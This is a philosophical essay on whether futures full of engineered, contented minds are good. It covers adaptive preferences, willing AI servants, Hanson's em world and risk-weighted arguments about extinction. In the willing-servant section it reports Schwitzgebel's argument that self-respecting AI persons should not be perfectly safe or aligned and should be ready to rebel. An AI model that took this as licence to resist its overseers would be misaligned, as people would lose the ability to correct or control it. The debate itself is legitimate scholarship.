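Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be both good and bad prudentially (for the person who has it), depending on the time from which we judge. Her argument relies on transformative experiences, which change what a person cares about.

Suppose the worker who once wanted to be a musician could have gone to a conservatory instead of the hall. The numbers here are invented and represent how good each life would be for her from then on.

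| | Life in the hall | Life in music |
|---|---|---|
| Judged before she enters | +2 | +8 |
| Judged after ten years in the hall | +4 | +1 |

Before she enters the hall, the conservatory would be better for her. After ten years, her friends and interests are all in the hall, and leaving for a musical life she no longer wants would make her worse off. Terlazzo thinks both judgements can be true on the most widely defended accounts of well-being. If so, the life she now wants need not be bad for her just because she used to want something else, and her present contentment doesn't show that entering the hall was a good choice for the person she was then.

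People justify choices by predicting that someone will later be glad of them, and this reasoning often works. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) compares two cases. A philosopher decides to work on her paper instead of seeing a film because she will be glad of it later, which seems sensible. A parent could likewise decide not to cure a baby's deafness because the child, having grown up deaf, will very likely be glad to have remained deaf. Many people find the parent's argument less convincing, though it appears to have the same form. An employer uses the same reasoning when telling new workers that they will be glad they came once the hall has changed them.

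*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a more extreme example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagines that he is married, loves his family, and is dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will replace all his desires with ones that are easier to satisfy, such as desires for mindless work and television. He would be more satisfied over his whole life if he took it, but he doesn't want to.

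If a person's welfare is just the total satisfaction of their desires, the pill would be good for Arneson. If it frustrates existing desires worth 50 and creates satisfied ones worth 70, the total rises by 20. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* defends preference-affecting views, on which it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but creating a new preference and then satisfying it has no value in itself. On these views, Arneson would lose 50 and gain nothing that makes up for it.

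On such a view, it is wrong for an employer to give workers the pill against their wishes. Creating a new mind also creates new preferences, so on this view a future with a trillion workers who get everything they want would be neither better nor worse than an empty future after extinction.

### Minds that were never any different

Suppose an engineer builds a worker who wants to work in the hall from her first moment of consciousness. She never hoped to be a musician, so she had no such desire to give up, and nobody has taken away anything she valued. Much of what people find troubling about adaptive preferences seems to be missing from her case.

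| Objection | Worker who adapted | Worker built adapted |
|---|---|---|
| She deceived herself about what she wants (Elster) | Applies if she did | Lapses, unless the engineer gave her false beliefs |
| Her contentment hides unmet needs (Sen) | Applies | Applies if she has such needs |
| She prefers something she shouldn't (Nussbaum) | Applies | Applies if the same goods matter for her |
| Her preference conflicts with flourishing and might change in better conditions (Khader) | Often applies | Lapses if nothing could change it |
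| She would have been better off changing in some other way (Terlazzo) | Applies | Lapses, because she has no earlier self |

Elster's and Terlazzo's objections depend on a history that the built worker doesn't have. A mind built with very different desires would probably have been someone else, which weakens the complaint that the engineer should have given this worker different ones.

Sen's point that people can be content while deprived also applies to minds designed to be content, because it doesn't depend on their preferences having changed. If an engineer creates someone with a body that overheats and no wish to cool it, her contentment doesn't show that she is healthy. But if she is software that runs equally well at any temperature, she doesn't need cooling.

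Nussbaum's objection still applies too, but we would have to argue again about which goods belong on her list, because she wrote it for humans. A mind that doesn't eat has no use for nourishment, for example. Friendship and practical reason are better candidates for goods that any mind as complex as ours would need, but we would have to argue for this.

The third condition in Khader's definition of an adaptive preference requires us to believe that the person might change her mind after living in better conditions. If an engineer makes sure that nothing could ever change a worker's mind, her preference isn't adaptive by this definition, even though the engineer has controlled it more completely than hardship could have. It would be unfair to blame Khader for this, because she wrote the definition to guide public institutions that want to help existing women. But it does suggest that if building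 such a mind is wrong, we should look for the wrong in what the engineer did.

Bruckner's test also becomes less useful for the built worker. She may reflect on her desire to work and endorse it wholeheartedly, but an engineer who can choose her desires can also make her endorse them.

### The willing servant

Philosophers have debated a case similar to this worker's, that of an artificial mind designed to enjoy serving people. Steve Petersen argues that creating such a mind may be permissible. Bales (2024) argues against this view in *Against Willing Servitude* and reports several of Petersen's points. If a servant wants to serve and enjoys it, serving seems to benefit the servant as well as the people it serves. Petersen gives little weight to our feeling that something must be wrong with this, because such gut reactions have a poor track record. He also compares the servant to labradors,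 which people bred to enjoy fetching because it helped hunters. Few of us think this wronged the dogs.

Bales makes the case as favourable to Petersen as he can. He assumes that the servants matter morally and are about as intelligent as humans. They are happy, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave at any time. They have wanted to serve since they began to exist, so nobody has brainwashed them, and they want nothing unrelated to serving. If there is an objection to creating even these servants, it can't be that they suffer. Bales argues that creating them would impair their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves. His argument goes roughly like this:

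1. Whether someone is autonomous depends partly on her relations with other people and on how she came to have her desires.
2. All of a willing servant's desires derive from someone else's. It wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room.
3. A being whose reasons all point at another's desires fails to respond to its own value. It therefore lacks self-respect, which autonomy requires.
4. People who build such a being treat it as a tool for getting what they want. This shows disrespect for its agency, and desires that come from disrespect of this kind aren't independent enough for autonomy.
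5. So creating a willing servant impairs its autonomy.
6. We have strong reasons not to impair anyone's autonomy, though other reasons can outweigh them.
7. So we have strong reasons not to create willing servants.

Bales supports premise 1 with a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student and Beth is not, until the dean hypnotises Beth and gives her a mind much like Ann's. They now want the same things, but it is natural to say that only Ann is autonomous, because of how each came to want them.

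Bales supports premise 3 with Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants, and is devoted to serving him in everything. Her servility seems to make her less autonomous even if she is content. Bartek Chomanski thinks the problem is her obsessiveness rather than her servility. Bales disagrees, and adds that even the wife has many desires of her own, while the servant has none.

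Premises 2 and 3 apply most clearly to a servant that wants whatever its owner wants. The devoted worker in the hall cares about the work for its own sake, so her desires don't derive from her employer's in the same way. But Bales also thinks that makers impair someone's autonomy if they give her desires because those desires serve the makers. If the employer built the worker to love the work for that reason, this part of his case applies to her too.

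In response to the labrador comparison, Bales points out that labradors have many desires that don't depend on ours, and often want to fetch for longer than we want them to. They are also much simpler than the servants, so respecting their agency may require less.

### The best reply, and Bales's answer

A defender of creating servants can reply that creating one doesn't make it worse off, because, like the child in Parfit's example of Clare, it would otherwise never have existed. If an act is wrong only if it makes somebody worse off, then building the servant isn't wrong.

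Bales holds that an act can be wrong even if it makes nobody worse off, as breaking a promise can be. He also imagines a husband who thinks his wife should eat something healthier and changes her restaurant order while she is away from the table. This can be wrong even if she ends up no worse off, and it seems wrong because it interferes with her autonomy.

Bales's closest comparison comes from Gregory Kavka, who imagined a couple having a child only in order to sell it into slavery. Bales agrees with Kavka that this would be wrong even if the child is better off as a slave than never existing. He explains why using Doran Smolkin's account, on which, roughly, we wrong someone if we create them with a life that lacks some of the central goods needed for flourishing, such as autonomy.

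This seems a good answer to the claim that building servants can't be wrong. Bales himself raises a worry that is harder to dismiss, which is that autonomy may matter to humans because of something particular about our psychology or culture, and a mind built differently might not need it. He doubts this, because he thinks anyone with a certain kind of agency deserves respect. Someone who doesn't share that view could accept everything he says about the deferential wife and still see nothing wrong with building the servant.

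Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) reaches a conclusion similar to Bales's, but more directly. *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* starts with Klara, the artificial friend in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara is about as intelligent as a human and wants nothing more than to help Josie, the girl she serves. At the end of the novel she stands in a junkyard, content with her years of service. Schwitzgebel grants that her existence makes several people happy and nobody unhappy, but he thinks nobody should build anything like her.

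His reason is that a person with self-respect can't be perfectly safe (reliably never acting against human interests) or perfectly aligned (having goals that match ours). A self-respecting person will sometimes put her own interests first, and should be ready to rebel if others oppress her badly enough. He thinks building persons who never would is morally equivalent to creating a master race and a race of slaves. In earlier work with Mara Garza, he objected especially to servants willing to give up their existence for trivial human wishes.

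In 2025, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims examined possible conflicts between keeping AI systems safe and treating them well. If Bales and Schwitzgebel are right, we could not remove such conflicts by making minds that cheerfully sacrifice themselves for us. Even if nothing we did to them went against their wishes, the problem would arise earlier, when somebody decided to make minds with those wishes.

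### A wrongful act can create a good life

Bales and Schwitzgebel argue about whether we should create willing servants. Neither claims that the servants' lives are worse than nothing. Bales's use of Kavka's example would make little sense if he were relying on that claim, because the couple in the example act wrongly even if their child's life is worth having. Conversely, a couple can do nothing wrong and still have a child whose life is bad for the child. They may take every reasonable precaution and have a child with an unforeseeable disease whose short life contains almost nothing but pain.

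The lack of autonomy may still make a servant's life worse for the servant. Bales thinks autonomy is a central good in a life, and he suggests in passing that being happy about one's own servitude could be a further harm, because happiness is the wrong response to it. If a servant's pleasures and friendships come to +8 and we subtract 5 for these losses, its life is still at +3. We would have to subtract more than 8 to bring it below zero, and the argument gives no reason to subtract that much.

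We can also imagine two futures that contain exactly the same contented workers. In one, an employer designed them to serve, and in the other, they evolved that way without anybody intending it. Bales's complaint about disrespect applies only to the designed workers. On a hedonistic theory, both groups' lives are equally good, so if one future is better than an empty one in terms of welfare, the other is too. On a theory that counts autonomy as part of welfare, the designed workers may be somewhat worse off, but that doesn't settle whether their welfare is above zero.

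Someone could count the wrong of creating the servants as part of what makes the designed future bad. If each life is worth +3 and each wrongful creation counts as −5, a trillion servants bring the total to −2 trillion, which is worse than an empty future. But this requires a theory of value on which wrongful acts make outcomes worse, and a reason to think these wrongs outweigh the value of the lives created. Bales offers reasons against creating such servants, and leaves readers to fit them into their wider moral views.

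So we could accept his conclusion, vote to ban the creation of willing servants, and still think a future containing them would be better than an empty one. To prefer the empty future, we would need a separate argument that the servants' lives are not worth living, or that the wrong of creating them outweighs the good in their lives.

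## Judging a future by its residents' values or by ours

When people call a future bad, they can mean either of two things:

- It is bad for the minds who live in it, because their lives are below the zero point.
- It is bad by the values of whoever is judging it, who may care about more than how well those lives go.

A future can be good for its residents but bad by our values, or the reverse. A future of contented people who have lost all interest in art may be good for them and still appal someone who loves art. Someone who cares above all about great monuments could welcome a future in which a miserable population builds them.

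Adaptation directly affects how well the residents' lives go, but it affects an outsider's verdict only through what the outsider values. Suppose a judge adds up the residents' welfare and subtracts 5 for each resident who isn't free. A worker with a welfare of −10 who can't leave the machine hall counts as −15. If adaptation raises her welfare to +1, she counts as −4. If she also stops wanting to leave, she still counts as −4, because this judge values freedom whether or not the worker wants it. A second judge, who subtracts points only when residents want freedom they lack, would count her as +1. A third, who values ambition, might think adaptation had made things worse.

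### Before disowning our descendants

Hanson argues that ems would have lives worth living, but he also has advice for people who would dislike the em world even if the ems were happy. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares them to parents considering disowning a child for refusing to fight in a war or for working for a cigarette manufacturer. He says the parents should ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of their core values, or an opinion they adopted to support a deeper value and could revise. To find out, they should study how the child lives and thinks.

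Hanson expects people in the next era to differ from us as much as we differ from farmers, or as farmers differed from foragers. Foragers who lived beside farmers often strongly criticised farming culture, and farmers often said similar things about industrial people. Many must have been tempted to disown any descendants who took up the new ways. So Hanson asks us to find out what our descendants would enjoy and take pride in, and to listen to their criticisms of us. He accepts that someone who does this and still rejects them may be staying true to her core values, and he doesn't claim she would be wrong.

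The comparison works best if the foragers were mistaken about farming, and perhaps they weren't. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the rise of agriculture as an example of competition taking the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming feeds more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and foragers had to move, die or start farming. But early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than foragers, so a forager who had studied their lives closely might have had good reasons to disown them.

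We may be glad that farming won, since we wouldn't be here otherwise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* why this is poor evidence that the outcome was good. Nearly everyone is glad that the process that created them didn't create people with different values instead. If we accidentally started a future full of minds that wanted to maximise suffering, those minds would also be glad we hadn't interfered.

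Carlsmith suggests that a better test is whether the ancient Greeks would, after reflection, be glad they didn't make our values more Greek. If we could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he might come to agree, in which case preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Similarly, we can ask whether we would accept the hell future after thinking hard about it, whatever its residents think.

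Hanson doubts that reflection has had much influence on how values change. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that human culture is very plastic and has changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy. He expects those rates to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, which would soon give our descendants very different values even without AI. He also thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. In a debate that Lantz describes in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson's opponent suggested that core values such as happiness have stayed fairly stable. Hanson answered that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do.

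Carlsmith thinks this puts Hanson in a difficult position. If the Greeks would be horrified by our values even after full reflection, and we should be as permissive as they were, then we should expect the future to horrify us even after full reflection. It is hard to see why we should welcome such a future. Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about trying to control what later people value, but he denies that this is always brainwashing. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that would create Sally, and we divert it to a button that creates Bill, we haven't brainwashed Sally.

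Hanson also argues, in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), that artificial minds would literally be our descendants, so fighting them because they are strange would be a huge evolutionary mistake. But an outcome isn't good just because natural selection favors it. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The plague would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would think the outcome was good.

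### Whether either side could be mistaken

When a critic at Econlib (2016) pressed Hanson to rate several futures from 0 to 10, he first said that he was an expert on facts, not values. He then gave a 2 to humans carrying on without AI until they naturally die out, a 5 to reaching the em era, and a 4.9 to reaching it if biological humans died out a year later. He found it hard to rate "hell" without knowing how many people would suffer it and for how long. The critic replied that he had expected and feared these ratings.

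They could agree about every fact and still disagree about the ratings, since someone who cares particularly about biological humans would subtract far more than 0.1 for their loss. In *Choices*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson says that any evaluation of the em era depends on the criteria we use. People who care only about the near future will rate it at zero no matter how it turns out. Whether some criteria are better than others is a question for metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are about and what could make them true.

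A realist about the badness of suffering thinks that suffering is bad whatever anyone's attitude to it. If a worker has 10 units of distress, it counts equally against the future whether she resents it or is proud of enduring it. On this view, adaptation can make her suffering less bad only by reducing the distress itself, and if Heathwood is right, removing her dislike of the sensation would be enough to do so.

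For a realist, a principled ranking has to be correct as well as consistent. The minds that want to maximise suffering might never contradict themselves, but they would rank the worst futures as the best. Still, a realist need not always prefer our judgement to the residents'. As Assadi points out, if people can investigate moral facts much as they investigate physics, later generations may understand ethics better than we do. We should then take the residents' opinion seriously if they reached it by inquiry, but not if an employer selected them for holding it.

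The main objection to realism is that it is unclear how we could know such facts. Natural selection would have given us a horror of pain whether or not pain is bad in itself, because pain usually means injury. Realists can answer that we learn that agony is bad by feeling it, without trusting an instinct. Their opponents can reply that feeling agony shows only how much we want it to stop.

Other philosophers think that whether a future is bad depends on the attitudes of whoever is judging it. The residents' approval and the outsider's horror can then both be correct, just as the same curry can be too hot for one person and too mild for another. This view doesn't imply that outsiders should defer to residents, because a judge may or may not value deference. Someone who hates suffering more than she values tolerance has no reason to defer to people who celebrate suffering.

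On this kind of view, "principled" means little more than "consistent". An outsider can check that she applies the same standards to ems as to her neighbours and that she isn't treating a revisable opinion as a core value, but there is nothing else for her to get right. Critics object that this makes it too hard to be morally mistaken. She can fight the suffering-maximisers, but she can't say they are wrong in any sense they would have to accept. The view also seems to imply that we could improve a hell future by taking a drug that stopped us minding it. Its defenders have a good answer to this second objection, which is that we judge the future by the values we have now, and the drug would improve nothing by those values.

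A third position holds that a future's value depends on what judges would accept if they were fully informed and had thought carefully. Hanson's advice to study our descendants fits this position. Here too, a principled ranking has to be more than consistent, because a consistent judge may be badly informed. The outsider may not know how ems feel, and a worker who has known only the hall may not know what she is missing.

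But there may be no single correct way of idealising people's values. Assadi notes that different methods could give different results, and that people with different starting values might not converge even if they used the same method. The hall makes this problem worse, because an outsider might have to live there for a year to be fully informed about it, and the year might change what she cares about as well as what she knows. If she then approves of the hall, she may have learned that the work is absorbing, or she may only have adapted like the workers by losing interest in everything else.

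Bostrom suggests that an upload who wants to alter its own mind could first make a copy of itself and give the copy the power to reverse the changes within a set time if the copy thinks they are for the worse. The outsider could take the same precaution before she enters the hall. But her copy would judge by her old values, so this helps only if those are the values that should count.

### Futures with no fun, or nobody in them

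If the values we settle on include more than welfare, competition might destroy much of what we value without making anyone suffer. Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution has gone well so far and will probably continue to. Part of evolution's past success may have been luck. Even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, everyone able to think about the question would live on one of the others. He describes two ways things could go wrong from here, though he doesn't predict either.

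In the scenario Bostrom calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds stay conscious but give up humour, love, games, art and friendship, because these no longer help them compete. People and animals may have evolved some of their apparently useless behaviour to show off their qualities to mates and allies, as peacocks do with their tails. Uploaded minds could reproduce by copying themselves, without needing mates. They could also hire auditors to inspect their minds and certify their abilities, which might take fewer resources than demonstrating them by writing poetry. The fittest minds might then be those that did nothing but repetitive work.

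In his other scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads start by renting a module that does arithmetic, then one for language, and eventually one that makes their decisions. Uploads that do these things for themselves lose out to more efficient competitors. If modules work best in combinations unlike a human mind, human-like minds may disappear. We don't usually think a corporation has experiences beyond those of the people in it. These combinations would have no people in them, so they might have no experiences at all. Bostrom imagines a society far more advanced than ours that is in a sense "uninhabited", because it contains nobody whose welfare matters. He objects to the machines' lack of consciousness, not to their having replaced biological humans.

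In terms of welfare, the uninhabited society is the same as an empty future, though it is a catastrophe compared with what might have existed. The world of drudgery is harder to compare with an empty future, because Bostrom says only that it would be "radically impoverished" in what gives life value, and an impoverished life can have positive or negative welfare.

Bostrom also considers a milder outcome in which conscious beings with hobbies survive in their present numbers, while their competitors take nearly all the other resources. Suppose the survivors' lives are worth +10 in total, but the future would have been worth +1,000 if their descendants had been able to use the rest of the universe. Bostrom calls this a disaster because of the lost opportunity, although +10 is still better than an empty future. Allan Dafoe's term "value erosion" covers such losses. Assadi explains that an evolutionary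 future with positive value can still be an existential catastrophe if it falls dramatically short of the best possible future.

### Contented people in *Brave New World*

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state breeds and conditions its citizens to like their place in society, and a drug relieves most of their remaining unhappiness. Nearly everyone is content, but they have little freedom and no families or serious art.

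Many readers find this world horrifying, though they should be careful about judging some of its details. In a review of *The Age of Em*, the Future of Life Institute points out that much of what Huxley described is now ordinary, including mass consumerism, drugs that make people happier, and freer attitudes to sex. Most people today would still choose our way of life over that of the 1930s. That supports Hanson's warning about hasty disgust, but our approval, like our gratitude to the first farmers, is weak evidence of improvement because we have grown used to the changes.

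An objective list theorist can say that the citizens' lack of freedom and depth makes their lives worse *for them*. Someone else can say that their lives go perfectly well for them but that the world is poorer. An empty world has no freedom, art or deep friendships either, so their absence can make Huxley's world worse than a good one but can't by itself make it worse than an empty one. To show that it is worse than an empty world, a critic has to find something bad in it that an empty world would avoid, or use a rule under which having only a little of a good thing can count against a future.

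Injustice is plausibly one bad thing that an empty world would avoid. Mogensen suggests that justice may matter only as the absence of injustice. If so, a world that conditions children for their caste is seriously defective in a way that an empty world is not. He doesn't conclude that extinction would be better overall, since other values matter too, and almost nobody has worked out how to add up injustices across a whole future.

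### What perfectionists can say

Perfectionists think excellence has value in itself, such as excellence in art, science or sport. Mogensen discusses the philosopher Thomas Hurka's version, in which the good consists in fully developing the capacities central to human nature. This kind of good is separate from welfare, and a person might sacrifice one for the other. Achilles, for example, had to choose between a short, glorious life and a long, contented one.

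Excellence of this kind doesn't seem to have an opposite, as pleasure does in pain, because nobody can develop a capacity to a negative degree. A perfectionist could still prefer an empty future, depending on how we combine the excellence of different lives. Suppose that 100 people have lived so far with an excellence of 10 each, and that a world like Huxley's would add 300 people at 2 each.

| How to combine excellence | Effect of adding Huxley's world | Compared with an empty future |
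|---|---|---|
| Total | Adds 600 | Better |
| Average over all of history | Falls from 10 to 4 | Worse |
| Total above a critical level of 3 | Subtracts 300 | Worse |
| Highest achievement only | Stays at 10 | Equally good |

Parfit seems to have assumed something like the rule in the last row when he argued that the highest achievements would come in future centuries. Hurka finds it much less plausible to add up excellence than to add up welfare. For excellence, he thinks averages, or rules that behave like averages in large populations, are more plausible. Mogensen illustrates this with Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired after *Apocalypse Now*. By the same reasoning, human history might be a greater achievement if it ended before a long decline.

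That may be right about how we admire a career, but it is a strange way to rank futures. Coppola's later films may have lowered his average, but they didn't make *The Godfather* worse, and people enjoyed some of them. Averaging over history also makes the ranking depend on facts about the ancient Egyptians, as it did for welfare.

Hurka also thinks that an achievement, such as climbing a certain mountain or proving a certain theorem, is most valuable the first time, and that the value of repeating it falls towards zero. If most ems are copies descended from a few hundred people and do similar work, a trillion of them might add very little excellence, however skilled they are. On the total rule, this only makes their future less impressive, but on the average rule, it could make their future worse than an empty one.

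Adaptation causes a different problem for Hurka's view. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, humans have evolved into the Eloi, small, childlike people who lost their intelligence because life became too easy to require it. If the good is to develop one's own nature fully, the Eloi aren't failing at anything, because higher thought is no longer part of their nature. So the view seems to imply that there would be nothing to regret if evolution removed every higher faculty from our descendants. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, and hard to reconcile with the spirit of perfectionism. Hurka's view would have the same implication for workers engineered to have no capacity for art or self-government. Huxley's citizens are different because they are still human, and conditioning has stunted capacities they might otherwise have developed.

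A perfectionist could close the loophole by measuring everyone against human nature. Both the Eloi and the engineer's workers would then fall short. But she would have to explain why human nature should be the standard for minds that aren't human.

Outside values can also count in favour of a terrible future. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something better, and Frick applies a similar idea to humanity. Someone might use this idea to defend humanity's survival in a hell future, but Cohen meant things that are valuable on the whole, and he excluded unjust social arrangements even if they have some value. Robert Nozick went further and wrote that, after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Mogensen thinks any minimally plausible moral outlook must allow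 that it would be better for humanity to cease to exist if a high enough proportion of future lives would be very horrible.

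## Ranking the futures under uncertainty

Someone who has chosen a rule for adding up lives and a standpoint for judging them may still not know how the workers in the machine hall feel. Engineers may have made them enjoy the work or only made them willing to do it, and the two groups would look much the same from outside. She then has to decide how much risk of the second, worse case to accept.

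### How sure we would have to be

Suppose the engineers build every worker to one design, so the lives are either all good or all bad. With probability p each life is at +1, and otherwise each is at −10. The empty future is at 0. On the total view, the expected value of each life is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10

which is above zero only if p is more than 10/11, or about 91%. The number of workers makes no difference, because it multiplies the good case and the bad case equally.

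This standard is demanding. In the earlier example with little selection, hearing a worker call her life worth living raised the chance that it was good from 50% to 82%. If that were all we knew about these workers, the empty future would still be the better choice.

A cautious person may want to be surer still. Expected value weights each outcome by its probability, but the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory, risk-weighted expected utility, that lets people give extra weight to the worse outcomes. As Mogensen (2024) explains in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, the calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the chance of getting it. If that function is p², the value of each life in the hall is

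−10 + 11p²

because moving from the bad case to the good one is an improvement of 11. This is above zero only if p is more than about 95%.

Both thresholds depend on how bad the bad case is. If a bad life has value −d, p has to exceed d/(d + 1) under expected value and √(d/(d + 1)) under the risk-weighted version.

| Level of a bad life | Threshold on expected value | Threshold with p² |
|---|---|---|
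| −0.1 | 9% | 30% |
| −1 | 50% | 71% |
| −10 | 91% | 95% |
| −100 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| −1,000 | 99.9% | 99.95% |

Adaptation can therefore raise the expected value of a populated future by making a good life more likely or by making the bad case less bad. At p = 80%, a future that risks −10 is worse in expectation than an empty one. If partial adaptation guarantees that no life falls below −3, the threshold drops to 75%, so the populated future is better in expectation.

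Caution matters here only because the workers' lives all turn out good or bad together. If the engineers' method instead worked separately on each worker, with a 93% chance of success each time, about 930 billion of the trillion workers would have good lives and 70 billion would have bad ones. The total would be almost exactly +230 billion, so on the total view there would be hardly any risk. If one design has a 93% chance of working for everybody, the expected total is the same, but there is a 7% chance of a trillion lives at −10, and someone who uses p² will prefer the empty future. Workers copied from a few hundred people would be closer to the single-design case.

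As the bad case gets worse, the threshold approaches certainty. In *Would Extinction be so Bad?*, Roger Crisp considers whether some agony is so bad that nothing could make up for it. He uses C. I. Lewis's test of judging an outcome by imagining going through all the experiences in it. Crisp asks whether you would choose immediate non-existence or an hour of torture by electric shock followed by a period of pleasure. He thinks it is not unreasonable to hold that no amount of pleasure would be enough. If that view is right, and torture is possible in the hall, even a very small risk of it may be too much.

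Crisp also gives reasons to think most of us underestimate agony. Torture victims often say they can't convey it, and Harriet Martineau, who suffered terribly from a tumour, found during a remission that she could no longer remember her pains. He claims only that extinction might be good, and that philosophers should give the question more attention. Lewis's test is least helpful for very strange minds, because we would have to imagine their experiences using our own.

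### Pettigrew's argument for extinction

In our example, the risk-averse person needs only slightly better odds than everyone else, but with other numbers, risk aversion can reverse the ranking. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, shows this with a model of humanity's future. Longtermists think that improving the very long-run future should be among our main priorities. Pettigrew grants their usual assumptions, including that a miserable future is much less likely than a happy one.

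| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

Value is measured here in years of extremely happy human life. A donor can choose between two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The Happy Future Fund has much higher expected value, with a donation to it worth about a billion happy years.

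Pettigrew then replaces expected value with a risk-weighted version that raises probabilities to the power of 1.5, and the Quiet End Foundation now comes out ahead. This level of caution isn't extreme. A birdwatcher who had it would think an even chance of seeing 100 new species, and otherwise none, about as good as being sure to see 35.

This happens because raising 1 in 100,000 to the power of 1.5 gives the happy future a weight of about 1 in 32 million, so it loses nearly all its influence. The miserable future, being the worst outcome, has its weight raised from its probability of 1 in 10 million to about 1.5 in 10 million. It therefore has almost five times the weight of the happy future, even though the happy future is a hundred times more probable.

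In Pettigrew's model, this result holds whatever the chance of extinction, but it is more sensitive to other changes. With a power of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund is again the better choice if art and science have value beyond the pleasure they give, and this makes the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good. It also soon becomes the better choice if both charities spend part of the money on improving the futures in which humanity survives. With a power of 1.6, though, the Quiet End Foundation is the better choice even if the happy future becomes eight times as good.

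So far, the argument gives only risk-averse people a reason to prefer extinction. Pettigrew tries to extend it to everyone with an example about eight hikers roped together on a mountain. Their leader can turn back or continue towards the summit, which risks a fall that would badly injure them all. Five would want to continue and three would not, but she has no time to ask them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that when our choices could seriously harm other people, we should give extra weight to the risk-averse among them. Most people are risk-averse, and people in the future probably will be too, so even someone who likes risk may have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

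He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermists' moral assumptions, but he stays agnostic himself and doesn't tell anyone to donate to a Quiet End Foundation.

Pettigrew's miserable future consists of lives of unremitting pain, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved nearly everyone. If adaptation has made the slaves content, the same society might belong in the mediocre row of his table. But in his model, a 1 in 10 million chance of misery on that scale is enough to reverse the ranking, so even a very small doubt about the adaptation matters.

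### Replies to Pettigrew

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that we could make a miserable future less likely without hastening extinction, for example by working against permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. Whatever our attitude to risk, it is better to replace some chance of a miserable future with a chance of a happy or mediocre one than with a chance of extinction.

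Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that anyone could bring about a peaceful extinction. People want children, and voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having them. The more realistic routes to extinction, such as war, engineered diseases and dangerous AI, could leave survivors in exactly the kind of future we wanted to avoid. This is a good reply to anyone thinking of acting on Pettigrew's argument, but it doesn't answer whether an empty future is better than a gamble on a hellish one. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether earlier extinction would be better if those were the only options.

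They explain the hikers' case differently. Perhaps the leader should turn back because she has no right to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the doctor doesn't know how the patient feels about risk in general.

A further difficulty is that our choices affect which people will exist and what their attitudes to risk will be. In one of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, you can have a child in your twenties who will grow up risk-averse and has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. Or you can wait and have a different child, who will grow up risk-loving and is certain to have a satisfactory life. Either choice is wrong by the attitude of the child you have, because the risk-averse child's attitude favours waiting and the risk-loving child's favours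 the gamble.

Designed minds would make this worse. If the workers' own attitudes to risk determined which risks we could take with their lives, an employer could justify a reckless gamble by building workers who love taking risks.

Mogensen has a more general objection. He thinks that to respect people's attitudes to risk, we should work out how good a gamble is for each person, using her own attitude, before combining the results. But a worker who exists only if humanity survives has no welfare level in an empty future, so we can't complete the calculation for her. Pettigrew instead adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome and applies a single risk attitude to the totals, but Mogensen argues that this no longer respects the individuals' attitudes.

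These objections seem strong against the claim that everyone should choose cautiously on behalf of future people. They don't apply to someone who is cautious on her own account, so Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also test the theory that allows such caution. They imagine that civilisations on two planets will share the same fate, with a 70% chance of utopia, worth +100 on each planet, and a 30% chance of dystopia, worth −100. With p² as the risk function, the gamble on one planet is worth −2, so a risk-averse humanity would prefer extinction, which is worth 0. It could end its own civilisation now, or first wait to see whether it becomes able to reach the other planet and prevent a civilisation there too. There is a 50% chance that it will.

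The risk-weighted value of acting now is −2 and that of waiting is −15.5, even though waiting might let humanity stop a second gamble that it also thinks isn't worth taking. The possibility of preventing the second gamble reduces the weight on the best outcome so much that the whole prospect looks worse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't decide whether this is a reason to give up the theory, but it is at least a reason not to trust the 95% threshold too much.

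### Uncertainty about the right rule

We may be as unsure about how to add up lives as we are about how the workers feel. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, point out a problem with responding to this uncertainty by following whichever theory seems most likely to be true. Someone with many theories in mind might give her favourite only a 10% chance of being true, so she could choose an option that she is 90% sure is much worse than another.

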